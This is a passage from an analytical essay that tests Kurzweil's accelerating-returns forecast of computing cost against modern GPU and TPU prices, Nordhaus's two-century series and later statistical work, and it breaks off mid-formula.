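Kurzweil fitted his double exponential to twentieth-century machines, so we can test it as a forecast against chips sold since then. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives $1.08 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second per \$1,000 for 2023, about the capacity he assigns to a human brain. For 2026 it gives $1.10 \times 10^{17}$, ten times as much. Actual chips were far below the curve in 2023, and the gap has widened since. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a calculation.

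### What \$1,000 bought in 2023

NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in October 2022 for \$1,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the H100 cost about \$30,000 in 2023. Both chips do 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose circuits and much faster 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic on matrix circuits. Tom's Hardware lists the RTX 4090 at 82.6 trillion operations per second in 32 bits, 661 trillion in 16 bits and 1,321 trillion in 8 bits. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures include NVIDIA's doubling for sparsity, so the dense figures are half as large. NVIDIA's matrix ratings for the H100 also assume sparsity, and Epoch AI puts the dense ratings at about 990 trillion in 16 bits and 1,980 trillion in 8 bits.

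| Number format | RTX 4090: operations per second per \$1,000 | Formula is higher by | H100: operations per second per \$1,000 | Formula is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $5.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 210 times | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 4,800 times |
| 16-bit, dense | $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 52 times | $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 330 times |
| 16-bit, sparse | $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 26 times | $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 160 times |
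| 8-bit, dense | $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 26 times | $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 160 times |
| 8-bit, sparse | $8.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 13 times | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 80 times |

The 32-bit row is the closest match to the rest of Kurzweil's chart, because a sparse 8-bit operation is much less work than the additions and instructions he counted for earlier machines. The formula passed the RTX 4090's 32-bit figure in 2015 and its sparse 8-bit figure in 2019, so the card was seven years behind the formula in 32 bits and three years behind in sparse 8-bit. AMD's RX 7600, a cheaper card, did somewhat better in 32 bits but was still a factor of 135 short of the formula.

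Inflation explains a little of the shortfall. If the \$1,000 in the formula means 2005 dollars, it equals about \$1,560 in 2023 dollars, which cuts every shortfall in the table by a factor of 1.6. The RTX 4090 would then fall short of the curve by a factor of 130 in 32-bit arithmetic and 8 in sparse 8-bit arithmetic.

### The gap in 2026

For newer chips, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, much as Gray did, and divides by what buyers paid. Dividing the result by eight gives the equivalent in dense 8-bit operations. This may overstate the figure for a chip that gets its best rating from numbers shorter than 8 bits. The table compares these chips with the formula's value for 2026 and with the RTX 4090 at its launch price.

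| Chip | 8-bit equivalent per second per \$1,000 | Formula for 2026 is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 250 times |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 270 times |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 330 times |
| NVIDIA GB300 | $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 620 times |
| NVIDIA H100, at its 2025 price | $7.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 1,400 times |

Epoch AI's sales data end in the last quarter of 2025. The shortfalls would be a little under half as large if measured against the formula's value for 2025, and counting skipped multiplications by zero would halve them again for the NVIDIA chips. Even so, the gap in dense 8-bit arithmetic has grown from 26-fold for the RTX 4090 in 2023 to 250-fold for the best chip in this table in 2026.

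The TPU v6e, a chip that Google designs for its own data centres, beats the three-year-old gaming card by only about 9 percent. The pricing also favours Google's chip, because Epoch AI uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, whereas NVIDIA's prices include a profit margin. Google's chips would look worse at the price an outside buyer would probably pay.

Google has since released the TPU 8t. According to *The Tokenomics of Intelligence*, a blog post by the consultancy Pythian, it has 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of the previous generation. No chip in Epoch AI's data has higher performance per dollar than the v6e, so the TPU 8t should reach at most about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ in the table's units, if the training gain carries over to peak speed. The formula's value would still be 90 times higher.

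### Kurzweil's own later series

Kurzweil's newer plot, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), shows the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023, in constant 2023 dollars. He starts with programmable computers so that the machines are more comparable, and says in the caption that rougher figures for electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. The later start leaves out Babbage's engine, whose inclusion Tuomi had objected to. It also leaves out the decades in which the formula's doubling time was longest, and a shorter window makes any bend in the curve harder to see.

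In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity* (2024), Kurzweil says the new series begins at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and ends at 130 billion. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a review of his forecasts twenty years on, identifies the last machine as Google's TPU v5e. Kurzweil also writes that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which gives a third point to compare with the formula.

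| Year | Kurzweil's 2024 series, per \$1,000 | Formula, per \$1,000 | Formula is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 7 times |
| 2005 | $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{10}$ | 4 times |
| 2023 | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 80 times |

Between 1939 and 2005, the formula closely matched the average growth of the series, with a doubling time of 19.8 months against 19.5 in the data. From 2005 to 2023, the formula predicted an average doubling time of 12 months and 221,000-fold growth, but Kurzweil's data show 16 months and 11,200-fold growth. Progress sped up a little, but far less than the formula predicted.

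The 2023 point is also a generous estimate. Google did not sell the TPU v5e, so its price had to be estimated. The chip does 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a value of 130 billion operations per second per dollar implies a price of about \$3,000.

Kurzweil no longer presents the trend as a double exponential. He describes the new chart as long-term exponential growth and "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. He told the investors it was "an absolute straight line", with the same percentage growth every year for 80 years. He still calls the underlying principle the law of accelerating returns, and says it works because each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. In his 2005 model, that feedback alone produced only an ordinary exponential.

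Kurzweil's vocabulary makes the change easy to miss. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, observed that he uses "exponential" very loosely. MIRI also did an early out-of-sample check, extending an academic data set with figures from hardware websites because it could not find the data sources for a chart Kurzweil published in 2012. Instructions per second per inflation-adjusted dollar were still growing exponentially, which is slower than Kurzweil's formula requires. Clock speeds had fallen far short of the projection he took from an industry roadmap for his 2005 book.

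Later in 2024, according to a transcript by The Singju Post, Kurzweil told a TED audience that a new NVIDIA chip had reached half a trillion calculations per second, again for one dollar. If he meant NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, Epoch AI's figures for the GB200 give only about 130 billion dense 8-bit operations per second per dollar. Counting 4-bit operations and skipped zeros would explain the fourfold difference. If he counted that way, much of the rise from Google's chip to NVIDIA's came from a change in how operations were counted.

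By Kurzweil's figures, his formula's value for 2023 was 80 times too high, but a forecast based on a slower growth rate would have been further off. Starting from the formula's value for 2000 and assuming the three-year doubling time that Kling took from Tuomi's data gives $5 \times 10^{11}$ calculations per second per \$1,000 for 2023, which is about 250 times too low. Kurzweil's data support fast exponential growth well but give little support to his critics' slowest estimates.

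But his dates depended on the acceleration. At one doubling every 16 months from the 2023 point, \$1,000 buys $10^{16}$ calculations per second around 2031 and $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ in 2045. The formula gives $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ for 2045, the year Kurzweil expects the technological singularity, when he thinks people will merge with AI. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives $10^{19}$ as the upper limit by then and $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ as much more likely.

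In the near term, the forecast in the main text of the 2005 book is easier for hardware to meet than the formula's. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, Kurzweil expected $10^{17}$ calculations per second per \$1,000 in the early 2030s, several years later than the formula's 2026. But the text then predicts $10^{26}$ by the mid-2040s. Reaching that from $10^{17}$ in 2032 would require a doubling roughly every five months, while the formula's doubling time never falls below eight months in that period. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil gives no clear reason for choosing the year in which new machines out-compute all human brains by a factor of a billion.

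### The 2023 revival of the curve

In October 2023, the LessWrong forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* again proposed the accelerating curve as a forecast. The poster added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's old chart and judged that hardware since 1995 was still essentially on trend. The poster's own curve had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, while recent studies had found two to three years. Computing would become about 10 times cheaper by 2030 under an exponential forecast and roughly 1,000 times cheaper under the super-exponential one.

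The poster attributed the disagreement to the data window. A study of recent graphics chips covers a single technology, whose progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Only a longer window can include its successor. The poster wrote that anyone who had extrapolated an exponential over a decade at any time in the past century would have forecast too little progress.

The claim about past decades fails on Kurzweil's newer data. An exponential drawn from 2005 at the formula's growth rate for that year gives a 60,000-fold improvement by 2023. The actual improvement was 11,200-fold, so this forecast was five times too high, and the double exponential was twenty times too high. Short windows can mislead, because a record series does bend upward when a faster-improving technology takes over. But this window includes more than one technology, since it runs from the processors of 2005 to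 a Google chip built for neural networks.

One commenter asked for a backtest and did not understand how the curve could yield a 1,000-fold gain in seven years. The poster replied that the equation was an eyeballed fit to Kurzweil's curve, that 1,000 was a rough figure, and that the gain should be at least 100-fold. If the poster's doubling time started at 0.93 years and shrank as fast as in Kurzweil's formula, the gain by 2030 would be about 230-fold, also short of 1,000.

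The poster also added a table that mixed up number formats. It listed the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed, 82.6 trillion operations per second, as its 8-bit speed, and it used sparse matrix ratings for the H100. As a result, the H100 appeared to offer 2.5 times as much 8-bit computing per dollar as the RTX 4090. With the RTX 4090's real matrix ratings, which another commenter supplied, the RTX 4090 offers six times as much per dollar as the H100. The supposedly on-trend RX 7600 point also lies 135-fold below Kurzweil's formula, so either the poster's curve must run well below his or "on trend" must allow for very large misses.

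A third objection was that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. The commenter thought a practical machine would need over a hundred times the thermal energy $kT$, or about $4 \times 10^{-19}$ joules. The poster answered that the curve concerns price as well as speed, and that mass production could make chips cheaper even if they got no faster.

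Neither side is quite right. Landauer's limit is no obstacle in 2030, but cheaper manufacturing alone cannot deliver a 1,000-fold gain. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, or $3.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each dense 8-bit operation. That is enough for more than 800,000 bit erasures at the commenter's practical energy per erasure, and an 8-bit operation needs far fewer. A 1,000-fold gain over the RX 7600 would mean $8 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second for \$1,000. At the H100's energy per operation, that hardware would draw 28 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost another \$1,000 every 15 days, so energy efficiency would have to improve enormously too.

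Chipmakers can also cut their prices only so far. A commenter argued that scarcity had inflated the H100's price, and that at a manufacturing cost of about \$3,500 it would already offer more than $10^{15}$ operations per second per \$1,000. A former chip designer replied that this cost might leave out testing and packaging, and certainly left out research. In the year to January 2024, NVIDIA had \$61 billion in revenue and \$17 billion in cost of goods sold, so selling at cost would have cut its prices 3.6-fold on average. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had \$23 billion in revenue and \$12 billion in costs, so selling at cost would have cut its prices by less than half. Such a cut could happen only once, and AMD would have to stop paying for research to achieve it.

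The chip designer also thought the trend was slowing. According to a Wikipedia list of the cheapest computing in each period, a 100-fold improvement in speed per dollar took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. The corresponding doubling times are 11, 16 and 20 months. The list is weak evidence because it has only four dates, but its later figures are close to the 16 months in Kurzweil's data. The designer expected AI to help design chips by 2030 and keep progress from dropping too far below an exponential, but bet against a super-exponential over the next ten years.

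Data from the years since the post favour the exponential forecast. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar would grow 16-fold in seven years, or 35-fold at the top of the interval. A 1,000-fold gain would require 168 percent a year. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the period Epoch AI covers, which matches the poster's 10-fold path. The 1,000-fold path would have required a 15-fold rise.

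An average over all spending can lag behind the best chips, and progress can come in jumps, but the best chip in the data has also improved too slowly to keep to the 1,000-fold path. Epoch AI's figures show that average performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The poster also argued that Google's chips were pulling ahead of graphics chips, which other commenters disputed. The TPU v6e later gave almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, at Google's favourable cost. At the poster's price of \$4,730 for the TPU v5e, the v6e is 5.4 times better value than the v5e, but it was still the best chip at the end of 2025. To get back to the 1,000-fold path by 2030, average performance per dollar would have to more than quadruple every year from the end of 2025.

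### Jurvetson's dots

Jurvetson, the investor who warned against picking trend segments after the fact, has published updated versions of Kurzweil's chart. They run from the end of the nineteenth century to the 2020s and plot only the machines he considers the frontier of their day. He switched from Intel's processors to NVIDIA's graphics chips and then to chips that companies such as Google and Tesla designed for neural networks. He regards the whole curve as a double exponential, though he also describes the past 35 years as one doubling a year, which would be a plain exponential.

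Each step on Kurzweil's vertical axis is a factor of 100, so large misses look small. In 2016 he judged NVIDIA's Titan X, with 11 trillion operations per second for \$1,200, to be exactly on the line, but his formula gives a value seven times higher for that year. A sevenfold gap takes up less than half a step. Even the RTX 4090's 210-fold shortfall would span little more than one of the axis's roughly ten steps.

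The choice of number format can determine the trend. The RTX 4090 came about six years after the Titan X and has 5.6 times its 32-bit speed per dollar, which is a doubling every two and a half years. If the RTX 4090 is instead rated in sparse 8-bit operations while the Titan X stays in 32 bits, the gain is 90-fold and the doubling time is just under a year, almost exactly the poster's 0.93 years. Jurvetson's recent dots do use 8-bit ratings for AI chips. He argues that the chart should show what customers value, and 8-bit speed is a reasonable measure of that for neural networks. But a chart that changes units and machines at the same time cannot show whether the hardware has kept to the old curve.

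Prices are another weakness. Jurvetson left Google's chips off at first because Google publishes no price for them. He later added them using estimates, which he found slightly too favourable when he got better numbers. His most recent version also includes a 2026 point from Mythic, an analog chip maker in which he has invested, but that point is a prediction and so cannot test the curve.

The poster on LessWrong could not find a published account of how Kurzweil's dashed band was calculated. If it was drawn by hand, it has no stated width, and whoever adds a new dot has to judge by eye whether it fits. With a fitted formula, anyone could compute the value for 2026 and compare it with the chips on sale. On this axis, even a band one step wide and centred on the formula would include chips that fell tenfold short, which is about three years late.

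## Nordhaus's two centuries of computing costs

Nordhaus's series covers the same history as Kurzweil's chart, but with a documented method. The first version of *The Progress of Computing*, from July 2001, had 107 devices, the March 2002 revision had 187, and the 2007 journal article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, had 253. Nordhaus started from Moravec's data, found them poorly documented and partly wrong, and checked them against original sources. He also listed each machine's price and speed and fitted growth rates with standard errors, so we can see which years of data produce the acceleration.

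### One scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus's unit of computing power is a person doing arithmetic by hand. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 has a power of one. To put machines on the same scale, he used a formula from Moravec:

$$\text{power} = \frac{6 + \log_2(\text{memory}) + \text{word length}/2}{(7 \times \text{add time} + \text{multiply time})/8}$$

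The numerator estimates how many bits of information an operation handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions per multiplication. A five-digit number is 16.6 bits long, which contributes 8.3 to the numerator. Nordhaus credits hand calculation with a memory of one decimal digit, or 3.3 bits, which contributes 1.7 and brings the numerator to 16. The average operation takes $(7 \times 7 + 80)/8 = 16.1$ seconds, so the power is almost exactly one.

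This formula leaves out most of what modern computers do, so Nordhaus chained several measures together. Up to about 1944 he relied on the time a machine took to add. For the next three decades he also used an index by Kenneth Knight of the research institute RAND, who based his mix of operations on 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of real programs. The last of these, SPEC2000, includes programs for file compression, chess and quantum physics.

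A chain like this could drift over a trillion-fold range. To check for drift, a colleague of Nordhaus ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. These figures are close, but the check compares only the two ends of the chain, so errors in the middle decades could still distort the shape of the trend.

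### What a calculation costs

A buyer pays for a computer once and uses it for years, so Nordhaus converts the price into a yearly charge, which economists call the user cost of capital. He charges 10 percent of the price for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, or 7.2 million seconds. He then adds operating costs, including staff, and divides by computing power:

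$$\text{cost per unit} = \frac{0.20 \times \text{price}/7{,}200{,}000 + \text{operating cost per second}}{\text{power}}$$

The appendix to the 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing* has the figures for a worked example using the Burroughs Model 9, an adding machine of 1905. It cost \$359, or \$5,630 in 1996 dollars. Counting a fifth of that as the yearly cost gives \$1,126, or \$0.000156 for each second of use. The machine was 6.7 times as fast as a person working by hand, so work that would take a person a million seconds cost \$23 in machine time. Operating costs, mainly for the operator, raised the total to \$133.

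The table compares the Burroughs with three other entries in the appendix, all in 1996 dollars.

| Device | Power (by hand = 1) | Price | Machine cost of a million seconds of hand work | Total cost of the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 1890 | 1 | almost none | almost none | \$604 |
| Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | 6.7 | \$5,630 | \$23 | \$133 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 40,000 | \$3.3 million | \$2.30 | \$2.40 |
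| Dell PW420, 2000 | 50 billion | \$2,340 | \$0.0000000013 | \$0.0000000022 |

The Burroughs was nearly seven times as fast as a clerk, but its calculations were only 4.5 times cheaper because someone still had to key in the numbers. Between ENIAC and the Dell, the cost of a calculation fell about a billionfold, halving every 22 months.

Nordhaus admits that his user-cost assumptions are crude. Modern computers lose value much faster than the 10 percent a year he assumes. If the Dell lost 40 percent a year, its calculations would cost nearly twice as much, but that would undo less than one of the 38 halvings in cost between hand calculation and the Dell. The text of the 2002 version gives depreciation as 20 percent a year, but the figures in its appendix fit the 10 percent that Nordhaus stated in 2007.

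### The total gain and the growth in each decade

Nordhaus finds that computing power per machine rose about 2 trillion-fold between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. The cost of a calculation fell about 7 trillion-fold after inflation and 73 trillion-fold relative to wages. (His abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.) The fall relative to wages is larger because real wages rose about tenfold. Nordhaus prefers the wage measure partly because a general price index already includes computers, so dividing by the index partly divides computer prices by themselves.

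Deflating by wages instead of prices hardly changes the shape of the trend. It raises annual growth by up to about three percentage points in the early post-war decades and by at most two points later, which if anything slightly weakens the acceleration after 1945.

Nordhaus found only about tenfold progress before the war, so nearly all of the gain came after 1940. In the abstract of the September 2001 version of *The Progress of Computing*, he put growth from 1940 to 2001 at 55 percent a year, a doubling every 19 months.

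Nordhaus estimated the rate in each decade by fitting a spline to the logarithm of cost, here a line of connected straight segments whose slope can change at preset dates ten years apart. He reports logarithmic rates, which are well below ordinary percentages when growth is fast. His 45 percent a year for 1945 to 1955 equals 57 percent in ordinary terms. The table converts the rates from his 2007 paper to ordinary percentages and adds the doubling time from Kurzweil's formula for the middle of each post-war period.

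| Period | Growth per year in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years | 4.1 years in 1900 |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

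In Nordhaus's data the doubling time grew for three decades after World War II, dropped sharply in 1985 and then grew a little again. Only the speed-ups in 1945 and 1985 are clearly significant. The slowdown in 1975 is borderline, and the one in 1995 could easily be noise.

Nordhaus's 2002 spline, with breaks every ten years from 1940, has the same broad pattern, except that growth was still speeding up slightly in the last decade. Its doubling times are 1.4 and 1.5 years in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.6 and 2.7 years in the next two decades, and 1.3 and 1.2 years after 1980. Whether progress was accelerating or slowing at the end of the century depends on which version we use, and the change in the last decade is not statistically significant in either.

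### Moving the first year

The table uses the 2007 decade rates to show the effect of the starting year. Every window ends in 2006, and the table gives the average doubling time in each half of the window.

| First year of data | Doubling time, first half | Doubling time, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 115 years | 1.9 years |
| 1900 | 9.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1945 | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
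| 1965 | 2.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 1985 | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

The trend bends sharply upward if the data start in 1850 or 1900, because the first half of the period consists mostly of adding machines. Starting in 1945 leaves a modest acceleration, all of it from the speed-up in 1985. Starting in 1965 gives a stronger bend, but only because the data then begin in the slow years before 1985. Starting in 1985 gives a slight downward bend.

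The trend also depends on the last year included in the fit. A fit to the data from 1945 to 1985 would bend downward, as the doubling time lengthened from 1.6 years in the first two decades to 2.4 in the next two.

The speed-up of the 1980s is therefore the main post-war evidence for acceleration. It happened within one technology, so a takeover by a new kind of component can't explain it, although cheap microprocessors did displace larger machines built from transistors. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before his paper came from microprocessors descended from the Intel 4004 of 1971, running stored programs on a basic design from 1946. He also cites independent evidence that chip makers had shortened their product cycle from three years to two.

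But Nordhaus's way of measuring performance also changed at about this time. On the 2002 scale, the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of 1978, has a power of one million units by definition. The appendix lists it at 6.4 million, though, because Nordhaus scored many pre-1980 machines by averaging Moravec's and Knight's formulas. A later VAX with a faster clock, scored by benchmarks, gets only 1.7 million. If the formulas overrated other machines of the 1960s and 1970s by as much, the appendix understates both the cost of their calculations and the growth in the years of the switch.

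The best machines in the appendix suggest how much this could matter. An IBM 360/44 offered the cheapest computing in 1966, and no machine beat it until 1974. From the 360/44 to the Commodore PET, a home computer of 1977, computing per dollar doubled every 4.8 years. Dividing the 360/44's performance by 6.4, the VAX's factor, cuts that doubling time to 2.2 years. Nordhaus called the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s an open question, and the switch of measures may explain much of it. The later speed-up remains after the correction, since the best machines doubled their computing per dollar every 1.3 years from 1986 to 2002.

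The size of the speed-up also depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus found that from 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 86 percent a year on his index but 68 percent on WorldBench, a test based on ordinary personal-computer programs. The WorldBench rate is not far above the 57 percent he found for 1945 to 1955. He argues that benchmarks probably understate progress over the long run, because early machines could not have run today's programs. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that the understatement was larger after 1985 than before.

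### A break or a smooth curve

Nordhaus describes the wartime change as a break. He ran a Chow test, which checks whether the same line can describe the data before and after a given date, and found that 1944 fit best, though nearby years fit almost as well. A smooth accelerating curve could also connect slow growth before the war to fast growth after it, but only if growth built up during the decades before the war, which a broken line does not require.

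In Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar improves about 6,000-fold from 1900 to 1940. Nordhaus's pre-war growth rate implies a gain of 27 percent, and even a rate two standard errors higher implies less than a threefold gain. His pre-war data are weak, but the errors are too small to hide a 6,000-fold gain. He found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

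Individual machines also support the flat line. In the 2002 appendix, the 1935 Marchant Model M calculator had a machine cost per unit of work only 3 percent lower than that of the 1905 Burroughs. Bell Labs' Model I, a 1939 relay computer, cost more per calculation than a clerk in 1890. ENIAC, seven years later, was nearly 300 times cheaper per calculation than the Model I. In 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five contests.

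Progress may have stayed flat for so long because an office calculator could work no faster than a person could enter numbers, which left little to gain from better gears and motors. Electronic computers with stored programs removed that limit. This supports the view that a new technology took over, rather than the gradual feedback in Kurzweil's model.

However, Moravec's thousandfold gain over hand methods by 1940 does not fit the flat line. Nordhaus puts the best pre-war machines at only 10 to 100 times hand speed. Verified prices and working speeds for more machines from the 1920s to the early 1950s would help settle this. Gradually rising growth through the 1930s would favour a curve, while a flat stretch followed by a jump would favour a break.

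Neither simple model fits the postwar data well. One break in 1944 followed by constant growth misses the speed-up in 1985, and a smooth accelerating curve misses three decades in which growth slowed. A broken line with two upward breaks fits better, but its extra parameters would improve the fit even if the second break were spurious. Nagy and colleagues formally tested broken lines against smooth curves on other data.

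### Why official computer prices fell more slowly

Government statistics show much slower progress than Nordhaus does. In the 2002 version he compared his series with the price index for computers and related equipment from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). From 1970 to 2001, before adjusting for inflation, the official index fell 12 percent a year, while his cost of computing fell 35 percent a year.

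The official price series also shows no acceleration. After inflation, it fell 18.7 percent a year from 1969 to 2004 and 17.8 percent a year from 1990 to 2004. Nordhaus's cost of computing, however, fell faster in the 1990s than over the whole period since 1969. Any claim that computers improved at an accelerating pace after 1969 therefore depends on measures of performance rather than official prices.

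The official indexes are hedonic, like the estimates Tuomi collected. Nordhaus objects that they mostly put a value on a computer's parts, while buyers want work done. One government model included clock speed, memory, disk size, the presence of speakers and a ZIP drive, and the maker's name, but no test of how fast the computer ran programs. Such a model measures performance correctly only if the price of each part reflects what the part adds to performance. In an earlier study of lighting, Nordhaus found a large gap between an index built from the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity and one built from the price of the light itself.

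He also argues that the estimates are unstable. In a study by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, the estimated value of memory and disk space switched between positive and negative from year to year, and the value of speed changed by more than a factor of ten. Depending on the statistical model, their quality-adjusted price for desktop computers fell by 9.7 to 36.6 percent a year between 1989 and 1992.

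But part of the gap arises because the official index, like Tuomi's price data, covers more than computation. It includes printers and terminals, which got cheaper more slowly. The processor is also only part of a computer's cost, as in Nordhaus's example of a \$218 processor in an \$809 Dell. If computation had shrunk from all of a computer's cost in 1965 to a quarter in 2005, excluding the other parts would raise the annual price decline from 45 to 48 percent. That explains only a small share of the gap, so much of the rest has to come from the flaws he sees in hedonic models.

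Nordhaus's estimate is closer to other academic estimates than it looks in his 2007 table. The table lists an annual fall of 57.5 percent for his own index in the 1990s and 37.2 percent for desktops in a performance-based study by Paul Chwelos. But the 57.5 percent is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary fall of 44 percent a year, while in 2002 Nordhaus had treated Chwelos's result as an ordinary fall. In the same units, the two are about 7 percentage points apart rather than 20.

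Nordhaus's measure is better than an official index for tracking the cost of calculation. An official index is meant to measure the value that buyers get from the whole machine. Nordhaus has shown that it is uncertain how fast that value improved, but not that it improved as fast as his own series suggests.

### A series that stops in 2001

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls 13-fold a year, six times faster than the cost of computing. The computing figure covers 1940 to 2001, when costs fell 1.51-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* lists the lack of later computing data among the caveats.

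The claim that AI is getting cheaper "six times faster" than computing is based on a ratio of logarithms, $\ln 13 / \ln 1.51 \approx 6.2$, where 1.51 is Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2001. With his rate for 1975 to 1985 the ratio would be 12, and with his rate for 1985 to 1995 only 3.5. Epoch AI's own figure of 49 percent a year for recent AI chips gives 6.4. The claim therefore holds up on recent data, but only because Nordhaus's average happens to be close to the recent rate.

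An old cutoff harms forecasts more, because data ending in 2001 stop during a period of fast growth, before Dennard scaling failed. In 2002 Nordhaus saw no sign of a slowdown and extrapolated growth of about 80 percent a year. He expected a machine with the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at $10^{15}$ floating-point operations per second, to cost around \$2,000 by 2025. At the RTX 4090's launch price, that speed costs about \$19,000 in 32-bit arithmetic and \$2,400 in dense 8-bit arithmetic. His forecast was nearly right for 8-bit operations and almost ten times too optimistic for 32-bit ones. We need data from after 2001 to find when growth fell below 80 percent a year, and economists have since extended his series to 2022.

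## Six technology series tested statistically in 2011

Nordhaus found breaks in his series but did not fit a smooth accelerating curve to it, so his work does not show which of the two describes the record better. In 2011 Nagy and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute compared both kinds of curve on data for computing, storage and communication. They rejected a constant growth rate in all six series but could not determine which accelerating form was right.

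### Koh and Magee's data

The data came from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT, who published long histories of information technology in 2006. They tracked functions instead of devices, so a series continues when one device replaces another. Each function has a physical measure and a measure per dollar.

| Function | Physical measure | Measure per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
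| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical discs |
| Communication | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computation | Millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

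Prices are in 2004 dollars, adjusted with the price index for all US output. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. They typically end in 2005, according to the blog post *Going Beyond Moore's Law* (2011). Many years have no data, which is one reason Nagy's group kept only the record-setting points. The group also dropped the entry for a 2001 supercomputer after Magee confirmed it was wrong.

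Koh and Magee expanded Moravec's data for the two computation series, as AI Impacts notes. Kurzweil and Nordhaus drew on the same data, so these series are not new evidence. The storage and communication series are more valuable because they could have shown that computing was a special case, but they also bend upward.

### The model

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series and concluded that all six grew roughly exponentially. Ordinary regression of this kind assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors are independent, are normally distributed and have the same variance in every year. Nagy and colleagues examined the errors left over from such fits and found that the assumptions of a straight trend and independent errors failed, so they relaxed those two and kept the others.

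To allow for a bend, they used a family of transformations that the statisticians George Box and David Cox published in 1964:

$$f(y) = \begin{cases} (y^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \neq 0 \\ \ln y & \text{if } \lambda = 0 \end{cases}$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the upper formula approaches $\ln y$, so the logarithm is one member of a continuous family. Analysts usually look for the $\lambda$ that makes the transformed data follow a straight line, and then work on the transformed scale. Nagy's group instead set $f(y)$ equal to $\alpha+\beta t$, solved for $y$ and took logarithms:

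$$\ln y(t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how the growth rate depends on performance. Differentiating the trend gives $dy/dt = \beta y^{1-\lambda}$, so the relative growth rate is proportional to $y^{-\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is $-0.1$, every tenfold gain in performance raises the growth rate by 26 percent. If $\lambda$ is zero, the growth rate is constant.

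The errors $\varepsilon(t)$ can be correlated. For two machines built in years $t$ and $t'$, the covariance is

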